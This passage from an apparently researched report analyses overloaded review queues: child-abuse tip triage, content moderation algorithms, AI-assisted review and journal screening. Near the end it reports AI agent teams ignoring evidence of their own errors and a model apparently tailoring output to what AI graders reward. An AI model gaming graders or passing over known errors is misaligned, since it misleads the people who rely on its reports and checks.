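Prioritizing cases by severity works badly if severity means only how extreme an image is. CEOP, Britain's Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre, advised police not to rely only on the severity of images or the size of a collection to judge risk, and to consider the suspect's access to children. An extreme image may also be very old. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. A synthetic image can be just as extreme with no child to find, so a flood of them could fill the front of a queue sorted by severity.

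The cμ rule ranks items by review speed as well as harm. The reviewer takes the item with the highest c × μ, where c is the harm done by each hour the item waits and μ is the speed at which a reviewer can complete that kind of item, or 1/τ. For example, a suspect's laptop might take 20 hours to examine and cause 10 units of harm for each hour it waits, while a blackmail report takes one hour and causes 4. If the laptop goes first, the report waits 20 hours, which causes 80 units of harm. If the report goes first, the laptop waits one hour, which causes 10.

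The same comparison works for any two items, A and B. Taking A first causes c_B × τ_A of harm, and taking B first causes c_A × τ_B, so A should go first if c_A/τ_A is larger than c_B/τ_B. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always reduces the total harm, so the best order runs from the highest c/τ to the lowest.

The gain can be large when review times are uneven. In the earlier example, 90 items arrive a day, 99 in 100 take a quarter of an hour to review, and the other takes 25¼ hours. The average wait was 1.16 days. If every item does equal harm by waiting, the cμ rule puts the short ones first, and the average wait falls to 0.23 days, though the long cases wait 2.1 days. A long case should go ahead of the short ones only if an hour's delay to it does more than 101 times as much harm as an hour's delay to a short one, which is quite possible if the long case involves a child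 whom investigators need to identify.

Nobody measures c for a tip, so in practice staff have to judge it. The simple rule also assumes that every hour of waiting does the same harm, but a lead may lose most of its value on the day a platform deletes the data behind it. Where harm speeds up over time, staff can rank items by the harm the next hour of waiting would do, so an item moves up the queue as it waits.

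### Ranking by what a review could change

A review helps only if it could change what the agency does next. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this into a score for cases that an AI model has already assessed. They call it boundary regret:

BR = V(b_h) − r_a·b_h

In this formula, b_h is the set of probabilities after a reviewer gives opinion h. V(b_h) is the expected value of the best action under those probabilities, and r_a·b_h is the expected value of sticking with a, the action the model would have chosen alone. If the opinion leaves the best action unchanged, the score is zero. Before the review, a manager can average the score over the opinions the reviewer might give. Shah and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that this average equals the value of asking the reviewer.

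A tip desk might count pursuing a tip as a loss of 1 unit and missing a child in danger as a loss of 20, so a tip is worth pursuing if the chance of danger exceeds 5 per cent. Suppose one tip has a 50 per cent chance of danger, and a specialist's opinion would move that to 20 or 80 per cent. The desk should pursue the tip either way, so the opinion is worth nothing. A second tip has a 4 per cent chance, so the desk would normally close it. One time in five, the specialist would raise that chance to 16 per cent, and otherwise lower it to 1 per cent. At 16 per cent, closing the tip would lose 3.2 units on average, while pursuing it would lose 1. The opinion therefore saves 2.2 units one time in five, or 0.44 on average. The specialist should look at the second tip, and the first should go straight to an investigator.

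Shah and colleagues tested the score on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions. They compared the score with a simpler ranking, which sends reviewers the cases closest to the threshold between two actions. When reviewers had time for a tenth of the cases, the average gain per case over no review was as follows.

| How the test valued errors | Boundary regret | Closest to the threshold | Random choice |
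|---|---|---|---|
| Misses and false alarms equally bad | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| Misses five times as bad | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.053 |
| False alarms five times as bad | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Boundary regret clearly beat the simpler ranking only when both errors were equally bad. Child protection is more like the second row, where the two methods performed almost equally well and both gained nearly twice as much as random choice. A tip desk could therefore get most of the benefit by sending reviewers the tips it finds hardest to decide on, provided its threshold reflects how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

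The score depends on accurate probability estimates. In one simulation, a systematic error in the model's estimates caused the score to predict a benefit from review in about half of the cases where review had none. The X-ray test also had no queue and assumed every case took the same effort to review. A tip desk would have to divide the expected benefit by the review time, as the cμ rule does.

### What priority does to waiting times

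In 1954 the mathematician Alan Cobham worked out how long each group waits when a single reviewer takes urgent items first but finishes any item already begun. W₀ is the average time until the reviewer is free of the item in hand, and ρ_u is the share of capacity that urgent items need. An urgent arrival waits for the item in hand and for the urgent items ahead of it. By Little's law, those take ρ_u × W_u on average, so W_u = W₀ + ρ_u × W_u, which gives

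W_u = W₀/(1 − ρ_u)

Other items also wait for everything ahead of them, and for urgent items that arrive later and overtake them. Their average wait is

W_o = W₀/((1 − ρ_u)(1 − ρ))

For the unit that can close 100 items a day, with exponential review times, W₀ is ρ/μ. If 95 items arrive daily and 10 of them are urgent, W₀ is 0.0095 days and ρ_u is 0.1. Urgent items wait about 0.011 days before review begins, and the rest wait 0.21 days. Without priority, every item would wait 0.19 days. Priority therefore cuts the wait for urgent items by a factor of 18 and lengthens it for the rest by 11 per cent.

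Taking urgent items first delays the others only slightly because few items are urgent. If staff marked half of the arrivals as urgent, the rest would wait 0.36 days.

Urgent items still get reviewed quickly during a flood. The reviewer works on at most one item at a time, so W₀ can't exceed 1/μ, or 0.01 days. If 1,000 other items arrive each day, the urgent ones still wait only about 0.011 days. But the unit has time for only 90 of those 1,000 each day, and the other 910 join a backlog that it may never reach.

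A very long case can still block an urgent one. With the uneven review times from the earlier example and 95 arrivals a day, an urgent item waits 0.14 days on average, because the reviewer may have just started a case that takes half a day. If the reviewer puts that case aside and returns to it later, the average wait falls to 0.014 days. In a team, the first person to finish can take the urgent item, so interrupting long cases helps most in small teams.

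### When triage makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that staff recognise every urgent item. Real triage misses some urgent items and wrongly marks some non-urgent ones as urgent. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the ten urgent cases that arrive each day and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other items. If N other items arrive each day, the urgent lane receives 9 + 0.05N items. It overloads when that total reaches 100, which happens when N is about 1,820. If triage wrongly marks only 1 per cent of the other items, the limit rises to about 9,100.

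For a unit that can close μ items a day and receives U urgent ones, the limit is

N = (μ − sU)/f

where s is the share of urgent items that triage catches and f is the false-urgent rate, the share of other items it wrongly marks as urgent. Catching all ten urgent cases would barely change the limit, because they take up so little capacity. Halving f would double it.

| Other items a day | Wait in the urgent lane, f = 5 per cent | Share of that lane truly urgent | Wait in the urgent lane, f = 1 per cent | Share of that lane truly urgent |
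|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.011 days | 68 per cent | 0.011 days | 91 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.024 days | 15 per cent | 0.012 days | 47 per cent |
| 1,800 | 1 day | 9 per cent | 0.014 days | 33 per cent |
| 9,000 | No stable average | Under 2 per cent | 1 day | 9 per cent |

The urgent lane may become less accurate before it becomes slow. If 1,000 other items arrive each day and 5 per cent of them are wrongly marked urgent, urgent cases still wait only 0.024 days, but 17 of every 20 items in the lane are false alarms. Reviewers may then miss real cases because of the low-prevalence effect.

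At moderate load, the tenth urgent case, which triage missed, is worse off than it would be if no cases were given priority. In a flood, it sits among hundreds of ordinary items that investigators may never open.

These limits assume that triage takes no reviewer time. If a person spends one minute on each item, the limit at a 5 per cent false-urgent rate falls from 1,820 to about 1,090. At 1 per cent it falls from 9,100 to about 2,090, because most of the team's day goes on triage. Manual triage removes much of the benefit of a low false-urgent rate, which is one reason agencies want software to do the triage.

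### How British police rank suspects

The Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool (KIRAT) has the best published evidence of any police tool described here. Kent Police and the University of Liverpool developed it to identify which people suspected of having abuse images are most likely to abuse a child in person. *KIRAT* (Long, Alison and colleagues, 2016) examined the tool's second version using the files of 374 convicted offenders from 11 UK police forces, 170 of whom also had convictions or allegations for sexual offences against children in person. The tool is a decision tree with four steps and 17 variables, including previous convictions and access to children.

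KIRAT placed 97.6 per cent of the higher-risk group in its "high" or "very high" levels, but only 62.3 per cent of the lower-risk group in the "low" or "medium" levels, a false-urgent rate of about 38 per cent. In the example unit, a rate this high would overload the urgent lane once about 240 other items arrived each day. KIRAT is therefore a reasonable way to order cases when there are already few suspects, but it would not protect a unit well against a flood of raw tips.

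The 38 per cent may be too pessimistic, because some offenders in the lower-risk group may have abused children without anyone finding out. The 97.6 per cent may be too optimistic, because previous convictions helped to define the higher-risk group and the tool also looks at them. The researchers also seem to have chosen the 17 variables using the same files on which they measured the tool's accuracy.

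Later tests partly resolve these doubts. Rhodes (2023), in *An Evidence-based Approach to Prioritising Indecent Images of Children Offenders*, studied a version of KIRAT for international use on 1,148 male offenders in 12 countries. It still distinguished the two groups after Rhodes removed past convictions and allegations for offences in person. The University of Liverpool's *Research helping to safeguard children across the world* (2022) reports that a test on almost 500 further UK case files supported the second version, but that forces varied in how they filled in the form. The university created an online course to make forces more consistent. Rhodes found that officers identified risk factors no more accurately after the course, though they were already good at it and many had used KIRAT before.

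KIRAT covers only men suspected of image offences. The College of Policing's *Analysis of the implementation and operational delivery* says forces often add local tools, which makes decisions inconsistent across the country. It also says KIRAT doesn't routinely take access to children into account, although Long and colleagues list access among the things KIRAT examines.

Police have 24 hours to act on a very-high-risk case, seven days for high risk, 14 for medium and 30 for low. In April 2023, HMICFRS reported that forces usually met the 24-hour target, often narrowly missed the target for high-risk cases, and frequently missed the medium- and low-risk targets by a wide margin. Cobham's formula predicts much the same pattern for a unit near or above capacity.

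Police can also choose cases for reasons unrelated to risk. The inspectors found that forces often chose which intelligence leads to pursue based on how much their teams could handle. One specialist team put NCMEC referrals ahead of often riskier cases from police intelligence, partly because of the figures it had to report to a national board.

Forensic units can rank devices as well as suspects, by giving each device a quick preview before a full examination. If 100 devices would each take 20 hours to examine, a one-hour preview of each that rules out 60 of them cuts the work from 2,000 hours to 900. How well the preview works depends on the hash lists it uses. British officers who check devices at a suspect's home rely on the national Child Abuse Image Database, and HMICFRS found that in March 2022 forces had yet to upload the images from 1,655 cases. Some forces also stop grading images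 once they have enough for sentencing. This saves time on one case, but officers on other cases may then fail to recognise the ungraded images or have to view them again.

### What American agencies put first

NCMEC escalates only about one report in 400 as urgent, so its false-urgent rate can't be much higher than 0.25 per cent, even if every escalation was a mistake. Police are therefore unlikely to get an urgent queue full of false alarms from NCMEC. But a tip line can keep this rate low by escalating few reports, and NCMEC doesn't publish how many urgent reports it missed.

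Hash matching also helps NCMEC set priorities, because it lets staff concentrate on newer images, which are more likely to show ongoing abuse. Freshly generated synthetic images also count as new, so they would compete for the same attention. Each police agency can then reorder its own queue of reports in NCMEC's case management software.

The U.S. Code used to require task forces to favour leads that indicated "the possibility of identifying or rescuing child victims", including leads that suggested a serious offence or a dangerous suspect. Congress removed this requirement on 18 December 2025. The Code's *Duties and functions of task forces* still requires them to investigate leads and identify child victims, but with priorities "determined according to circumstances and by each task force".

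Rescuing children remains in the law as a goal. The U.S. Code's *Purpose of ICAC task forces* directs them to prioritise the investigations that their staff, using their training and experience, consider most likely to lead to "positive case outcomes and in the rescue of children". (ICAC stands for Internet Crimes Against Children.)

The old priority was hard to apply to tips that looked alike, because almost any of them might lead to a child. The new wording gives a task force more room to weigh the likely benefit of a case against the time it would take. But "positive case outcomes" could also mean easy convictions. A task force that judges itself by arrests might put a clear-cut case against a suspect with no access to children ahead of a confusing report of current abuse.

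Congress also barred most lawsuits and criminal charges over these decisions in the U.S. Code's *Establishment of National ICAC Task Force Program*. The protection doesn't cover intentional misconduct, malice, gross negligence or recklessness about a substantial risk of physical injury. It may make it easier for supervisors to leave weak tips unread. Federal and task force officials had told auditors that they investigated every tip they received, according to GAO's *Online Exploitation of Children* (2022). Where that is true, setting priorities only changes the order in which tips are investigated.

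The amended duty does not require task forces to test whether their priorities work. They have some research to draw on. *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program*, from the Justice Department office that funds the task forces (OJJDP), lists a 2016 project that used data from 20 task forces to recommend how to prioritise online investigations. Whoever sorts the reports also needs to learn the results, but GAO found in 2011 that NCMEC received only limited feedback from police on which reports had been useful.

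### Cases that never reach the front

Investigators can wrongly grade a case as low risk, and that mistake does much more harm when grades decide which cases come first. In September 2020 a British force learned that someone had uploaded two videos of a child being raped. It traced them to a 17-year-old boy who lived with his 12-year-old sister and two brothers, then did nothing more until July 2021, when it assessed the case with KIRAT and wrongly graded it as low risk. The force didn't monitor delays in low-risk cases, and when HMICFRS visited in March 2022, almost 18 months after the first report, nothing further had happened. The force had wrongly graded more than 30 suspects who lived with children as low risk.

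The risk in a case can also change after it has been graded correctly. A suspect may move in with a family, or a new complaint may arrive. HMICFRS's *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse* describes a force with 81 referrals awaiting action, some over a year old and others of unknown age. Nobody had checked for new intelligence on them. Another force passed lower-risk cases to local teams with no central rule for following them up, and one case waited a year. Meanwhile, referrals to forces from the National Crime Agency rose by 66 per cent, from 12,469 in 2023 to 20,704 in 2024.

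An ageing rule raises an item's priority as it waits. This protects neglected cases while ρ is below 1, but it can delay urgent cases in an overloaded unit. If the example unit receives 10 urgent and 100 ordinary items a day and promotes anything that has waited 30 days, its backlog grows by ten a day. After about 270 days the backlog reaches 2,700 items, and the wait in the ordinary lane reaches 30 days. From then on, every ordinary item is promoted to the urgent lane before anyone reviews it. That lane now receives 110 items a day, and the unit can close only 100. After another 100 days, a new urgent item, such as a report of a child in danger, waits about ten days.

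A safer rule is to recheck old items and move up only those whose risk has risen, instead of promoting them automatically. British police have had a tool of this kind since November 2023. It sets response times by level of risk and intervals for reviewing cases that miss them. In the example unit, a two-minute check of all 2,700 items once a month would take three hours a day, the time needed for six full reviews.

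Software can reduce even this work. Gwent Police places flags on suspects and their addresses in its intelligence and call systems. New information goes to an inbox that staff check daily, and they reassess the suspect's risk if necessary. This helps only if new information reaches the police, so a child whom nobody has reported still depends on the original grading.

A unit can also reserve a fixed share of its time for the ordinary lane. If ten reviews a day always go to the oldest ordinary items, the urgent lane has 90 left. With a 5 per cent false-urgent rate, its limit falls from 1,820 other items to 1,620. This modest reduction ensures that ordinary items still get some attention in a flood. The unit will still fall further behind on them, but it can see what kinds of cases are waiting.

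### Random audits of the low-priority pile

If reviewers open only highly ranked items, they never learn what the ranking missed. Even KIRAT's published test used convicted offenders, so it shows little about suspects whom police never pursued. Reviewers can check for missed cases by also opening a random sample of low-ranked items.

A small audit can expose a common failure. HMICFRS checked ten cases at one force and found that staff hadn't refreshed the intelligence in any of them while waiting for device examinations. If staff had refreshed it in half of the force's cases, the chance that a random sample of ten would include none of those cases would be about one in a thousand.

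Rare misses are much harder to find. With 1,000 other items a day and triage that misses one urgent case in ten, the example unit adds 951 items to the ordinary lane each day, one of them urgent. Ten random audits a day would find a missed case about once every 95 days, or about four of the 365 missed each year. Random audits can therefore measure how often triage fails, but they help few of the people whose urgent cases it misses.

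An agency also has to decide how many audits to give each type of report. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the number should be proportional to the square root of (importance × variability ÷ time per audit). If two types matter equally and take equally long to check, but one is four times as variable, it should get twice as many audits. However, the agency doesn't know the variability in advance.

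*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a policy called TRD-UCB for choosing which task gets the next human check. For each task, the policy compares AI predictions with the human answers collected so far and estimates how much variation the predictions leave unexplained. It then picks the task where a check should reduce error most for its cost. It uses the upper end of the plausible range for each task's variability, so a few lucky results don't lead it to neglect a task too soon.

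In a simulation with 2,000 human answers, the policy's expected error was 3.4 per cent above that of the best possible allocation, compared with 36.4 per cent for an equal split. The policy needed up to 22.7 per cent fewer human answers than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. In a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, it needed at most 4.5 per cent fewer.

An agency whose report types are fairly similar can therefore divide its audits equally among them and lose little. The policy helps more when the types differ a lot. In scenarios that Ye and colleagues built with large differences in importance, cost and difficulty, its error was up to 40 per cent lower than with an equal split. Tip lines may well have such differences, since a missed enticement report usually matters more than a missed meme. But the policy is designed to produce accurate averages for each type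 of report, so an agency that wants to find the individual child missed in triage would still need to aim some checks at the riskiest cases.

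## Letting software make the first pass

Software can reduce reviewers' work by settling some items before a reviewer opens them, or by shortening the review of the rest. Reordering a queue changes who waits but leaves the amount of work the same. The simplest tools reliably recognise copies. The evidence is much weaker for the most ambitious tools, which assess a submission's quality.

### Duplicates, bundles and known files

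When an image goes viral, a platform that reports each share separately can send thousands of nearly identical reports. NCMEC now lets companies bundle such reports into one. Reports to the CyberTipline fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, and NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents in the 2024 reports. If each 2023 report covered one incident, bundling explains 8.7 million of the drop, a little over half, and fewer incidents explain the other 7 million. The fall in incidents is weak evidence of less abuse, because companies may have detected or reported less of it.

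Bundling reduces the number of reports much more than it reduces the work. Suppose 120 of the tip desk's 400 weekly tips are duplicates that take five minutes each to close. Bundling them into the others cuts arrivals (λ) by 30 per cent but saves only ten of the 200 hours of work. The average time per tip (τ) rises from 30 minutes to almost 41 because the quick ones have gone. Utilisation (ρ) falls only from 1.25 to 1.19, so the desk is still overloaded.

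How the software groups reports also matters. Grouping them by user would have saved the imaginary task force detective the half hour spent on a user whom another platform had already reported, while grouping them by file might not have. Grouping by file can also do harm if it hides some of the users. Two users who share the same picture are two possible suspects, and one of them may live with a child, so each group has to keep every account visible.

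Hash matching saves reviewers from labelling known files again, but too loose a setting can flood a tip line with false positives, as Amazon's scans did.

### Sending the right items to people

A classifier is software that learns from examples people have labelled. It can then estimate how likely a previously unseen item is to be harmful, fraudulent or whatever else the reviewers are looking for. Large platforms could not do without such software. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If those reviewers each worked 150 hours a month and looked at every post, they would have about a seventh of a second for each.

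Platforms typically set two fixed thresholds for a post's expected harm. The software removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng modeled this arrangement mathematically to find its flaws.

In their model, the software works only from a post's type, meaning the features it can extract from the post. Posts of the same type can be more or less harmful, and only a human reviewer can tell which ones do harm. The software decides whether to keep each new post up for now and whether to send it for review. Whenever a reviewer is free, the software also chooses which waiting post the reviewer gets next. A harmful post does damage as long as people see it, but removing a harmless one is also a loss.

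Fixed thresholds depend only on the average harm of a type of post, which is a poor guide to where review helps. Suppose half of all mildly rude jokes do 0.1 units of harm an hour and the other half do 0.1 units of good. They average zero, so they fall between the thresholds and go to reviewers. Of posts about a breaking news event, one in five does 2 units of harm an hour and the rest do 1 unit of good. These posts do more good than harm on average, so the software keeps them all without review. That causes an average of 0.4 units of avoidable harm per post per hour, whereas keeping or removing all the jokes would lose an average of only 0.05, so reviewing a news post is worth eight times as much as reviewing a joke.

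Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the reviewers' workload. If a team has time to review 100 posts a day, thresholds that send it 5 per cent of posts work well when 1,800 arrive. On a day with 3,000 posts, the team receives 150 and falls behind by 50. On a day with 1,000, it receives 50 and sits idle for half its time while the software makes mistakes that people could have caught.

For each post, Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, compares the harm that review could prevent over the whole time people will see the post with the delay that adding it would impose on the queue. It estimates the delay from the number of posts of that type already waiting, and sends the post to a person if the harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, is larger. The more posts of a type are waiting, the more harm review must be able to prevent before the algorithm sends another. If people see each post for 24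 hours, review could prevent 9.6 units of harm from a news post and 1.2 from a joke. With a weight of 5, the algorithm sends news posts for review while fewer than 48 are waiting, and jokes while fewer than six are. Reviewers next take a post from the type with the most waiting, adjusted for how hard each type is to review.

The software also has to learn how harmful each type of post is, and it learns only from posts that people have reviewed. If it wrongly rates a type as harmless and never sends any for review, reviewers can't correct the error. When it does send one, the reviewer's decision comes only after the post has waited in the queue, and sending more posts makes that wait longer. A surge of a new kind of material can therefore leave the software out of date for as long as the backlog lasts.

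A second version of the algorithm deals with this by sending reviewers some posts mainly to get their labels. It picks a post whose type it is still too uncertain about and moves it to the front of the queue. Only one such post can wait at a time, so learning never takes up much of the reviewers' time.

The guarantee is about regret, which is how much worse the algorithm does on average than an idealised policy with the same limits on staff time. Leaving everything to the software, or sending everything to people, can make regret grow in proportion to ℓ, the longest time a post stays in view. With n types of post, BACID's regret grows no faster than √(nℓ). If posts stay in view 100 times as long, the bound for BACID rises tenfold, while the regret of the two simple policies can rise a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng prove that no policy in a broad class can have regret that grows more slowly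 than the square root of ℓ. The version that has to learn has some additional regret, which shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. When there are very many types, a third version groups those that take about equally long to review.

These are limits on how fast losses grow, so a manager can't use them to predict how many harmful posts will get through. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right and that each type of post stays equally harmful over time. But tired reviewers make mistakes, which the software then learns. And if synthetic material makes a mostly harmless type dangerous, software trained on the old labels will misjudge it.

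### When AI help relieves an overloaded team

Many review teams can't let software settle an item alone, but they can let it draft a decision for a person to check. Bartolucci and Vivo give two conditions under which this brings an overloaded team back within its capacity. Without AI, the team is overloaded if λτ_H is larger than C, where τ_H is the average time it takes to review an item by hand.

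The AI route has to take less human time in total. If a person spends r hours checking each draft, a share p of drafts has an error that the check misses, and each such error later takes R hours to put right, the condition is

τ_A = r + pR < τ_H

The formula leaves out the time the AI system needs to produce the draft. In Bartolucci and Vivo's earlier example, the average repair takes two hours and 20 minutes, so the 15 per cent of drafts that go wrong add an average of 0.35 hours to the half-hour check. The total is 0.85 hours with AI, compared with 1 hour by hand. If errors slipped through in more than 21 per cent of cases, using AI would take longer than working by hand.

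Enough items also have to go through the AI route. If a share x does, the average time per item is (1 − x)τ_H + xτ_A. The queue is stable only if λ times this average is less than C, which means

x > (λτ_H − C)/(λ(τ_H − τ_A))

With 1.1 arrivals an hour and one hour of reviewer time available per hour, at least 0.1/0.165 of the work, or about 61 per cent, must go through AI to stop the queue growing. In a cautious trial that sends only a third through AI, the queue would still grow, and a manager might wrongly conclude that AI doesn't help.

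Just above the minimum, with 70 per cent of items on the AI route, the queue is stable, but an item waits 52 hours on average before anyone starts on it. With every item on that route, the wait falls to about 14 hours, but the team would be overloaded again if the share of missed errors rose from 15 to 18 per cent. Such a rise is quite plausible, because reviewers under pressure tend to check less.

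In a team that isn't overloaded, the same AI help lengthens waits when fewer than about 0.76 items arrive an hour, because occasional items need long repairs. At 0.95 an hour, items wait four hours with AI and more than ten without, because a team near capacity gains more from the time saved than it loses to the long repairs.

Bartolucci and Vivo use the term "variance budget" for the amount of unevenness a queue can absorb before AI stops helping. They measure unevenness as c_s², which is 1.25 on the AI route in the example. The budget is only 0.75 for a team working at half its manual capacity, but about 2.6 for one at 90 per cent.

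If all tasks are alike and the queue is stable either way, a team always gets the shortest wait by using AI for every item or for none, so splitting the work has no advantage. In practice tasks differ, and a team could reasonably use AI for routine items and handle difficult ones without it. To know whether AI shortens the wait, a team needs to log the human time each AI-assisted item takes, including repairs weeks later.

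### Judging work that no test can settle

These conditions depend on how often the software is wrong, and current AI systems are often wrong about submissions that need judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Almost every other model did no better than chance. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

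An AI system wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. The models judging these pairs made some crude mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on 74 pairs written for different questions.

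Fable 5's score also depended on how much reasoning it did, and was only 48 per cent at the lowest effort setting. An institution that chose a quick, cheap setting to get through a flood of submissions might do no better than picking at random.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither side a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. That is a good reason not to treat 60 per cent as the limit of what AI can do. It is less reassuring for an overloaded institution, which would probably give each submission no more attention than the study did. The sample is also small, so each model's result has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

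Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to give a model this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on *TASTE*.

The task is hard for human researchers, who agreed with one another on only 53 per cent of pairs before discussion and without the confidence filter. Many close calls may have no answer that experts would accept, in which case neither better software nor more reviewers would produce one.

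Other tests have had similar results. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which research proposals had sound methods. It used 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR and compared the models' judgments with the original referees' scores. A summary of the paper reports that the models had a persistent optimism bias. An optimistic screen rejects few good proposals, but it also lets through many bad ones, so reviewers have nearly as much work as before.

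### Proofs, tests and other cheap checks

Checking is far easier when software can determine whether the work is correct. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof written in a formal language only if every step follows. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or how many thousands of lines it has. A reviewer still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author claims, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof by hand.

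Bichler and Gopal's paper on journals lists which of its results Lean has checked. The list includes the algebra behind several of the main results, but other results rest on ordinary written proofs. A referee could therefore skip some of the algebra and spend the time on the written proofs and on whether the assumptions describe a real journal, which Lean can't check.

Software projects can also automate some checks. A report of a security flaw can include a short program that triggers it, and running that program takes minutes. The project's automated tests can check a proposed repair before anyone reads it. Such checks would almost immediately have exposed the fake debugging session sent to curl, though people would still have had to decide which genuine bugs matter.

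Mechanical checks needn't settle everything to make a big difference. The example unit that can close 100 items a day and receives 110 needs them to settle only a tenth of arrivals to become barely stable, with an average time in the system of one day. If they settle a fifth, that time falls to two hours. (This assumes that those items would have taken as long to review as the others.)

Tip lines benefit less from this. Software can detect exact copies of known files and reports that lack an internet address, but it cannot determine whether the person in a chat is about to meet a child.

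### Screening papers at a journal

Journals have both kinds of problem. Software can rerun a paper's code and check its references, but someone has to judge whether the result matters. In Bichler and Gopal's model, a validity screen catches a share δ of flawed papers, and a second filter catches a share ζ of valid but marginal ones. The number of papers that reaches referees is

M = genuine + (1 − δ) × flawed + (1 − ζ) × marginal

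Suppose a journal can handle 460 papers a month and receives 200 genuine, 100 flawed and 150 marginal ones. Without screening, all 450 reach reviewers. A validity screen that catches 80 per cent of the flawed papers reduces that to 370. Spare capacity rises from 10 papers a month to 90, and the expected time in review falls to a ninth of what it was. But if cheaper AI writing then adds 80 marginal papers a month, reviewers again receive 450 and the gain disappears, even though the screen works as well as before. AI screening shortens review only if it frees more capacity than the extra submissions use up.

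Screening can also discourage people from submitting. If a filter makes marginal papers less likely to get through, some authors won't send them, so each improvement in the filter keeps out more papers than it catches. Bichler and Gopal suggest that screening may deter submissions of mass-produced marginal papers more than fabricated ones, which would make a filter for significance more valuable than you would expect from the number of each kind.

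A filter for significance would have to make the kind of judgment that models did badly in *TASTE*. Bichler and Gopal's basic model assumes that the filter never rejects a genuine paper. If it instead judged 60 per cent of genuine papers and 60 per cent of marginal ones correctly, it would remove 138 of 230 marginal papers, but also 80 of 200 genuine ones. The queue would be much shorter, but the journal would lose two-fifths of the genuine papers. These figures are only an illustration, because a score on pairs doesn't translate directly into an error rate for single papers.

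Polished writing makes screening harder. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest short in how likely the research was to succeed, so good writing is a poor reason to let a paper through.

Bichler and Gopal show that even a good screen can do harm if referees are too easily impressed by polish. Removing flawed papers makes the journal's endorsement more trustworthy and so more valuable to authors, who then put more effort into whatever referees reward. If referees reward polish over substance, better screening leads authors to spend more of that effort on polish. As polish becomes easier to produce, a smaller bias toward it is enough to make screening harmful. One remedy Bichler and Gopal propose is a review form on which referees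 assess the contribution and the evidence for it before making any overall recommendation.

### Mistakes that several checkers share

Using several models to catch what one would miss works well if their mistakes are unrelated, but models trained on similar material may fail on the same items. Suppose 1,000 bad submissions arrive, 50 of them of a kind that no available model recognises, and each model also misses a random 5 per cent of the rest. One model lets about 98 through, two together let about 52 through, and three let about 50 through, which adding more models would not reduce. If each model's 98 misses were instead unrelated to the other's, two models together would miss only about ten.

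Having several AI agents look at the same work does not guarantee that any of them will object. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the error.

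The study leaves out runs in which an agent caught a mistake and the team succeeded, so it can't show how often such teams correct themselves. An AI model did the annotation and may have blind spots. Still, the agents often had the evidence they needed and didn't use it. The study suggests giving that evidence to a judge that took no part in the work.

Submissions may also become tailored to the software that screens them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression, not a measurement. But if authors write with such a model and a journal screens with a similar one, a high score may show little more than that the two models favor the same kind of writing.

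People therefore have to check some of what the software has settled, and only a sample chosen without regard to the software's output will reliably include the items it got wrong with high confidence. In the example, checking the submissions on which two models disagree would uncover about 90 of the 1,000 bad submissions but none of the 50 that both models always miss. Lykouris and Weng's queue for labels has a similar weakness, because it picks the types for which the software's estimates are uncertain.

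If those 50 submissions are among 10,000 that the software has passed, a random sample of 600 will contain three of them on average. That may be enough for an alert auditor to notice the pattern and for the software to start learning it. Auditors should see each submission before they see the software's verdict, because people who have already read a machine's answer tend to agree with it.

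## Limiting what enters the queue

Besides filtering what people have already sent, an institution can restrict how much each person may send, charge for submissions, check who the senders are or stop rewarding senders. These measures take little reviewer time, but each burdens someone else, often an honest sender. Their effects are hard to measure because institutions introduced many of them while AI tools were improving quickly.

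### What curl tried

Brockmeier describes three milder measures that the curl project tried before it stopped paying for bug reports. Its submission form asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but they stopped answering honestly after the first few reports. The project also banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. The third measure, public shaming, helped a little.

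Honest reporters could answer the question on the form with almost no effort, but it failed because the team couldn't check the answers. Naito argues that reviewers who can't verify these answers have to treat every submission as possibly machine-written. Detection software is a poor substitute for verification. In one study he cites, widely used detectors labelled more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated, so using detectors to enforce a disclosure rule would punish people for writing in a second language.

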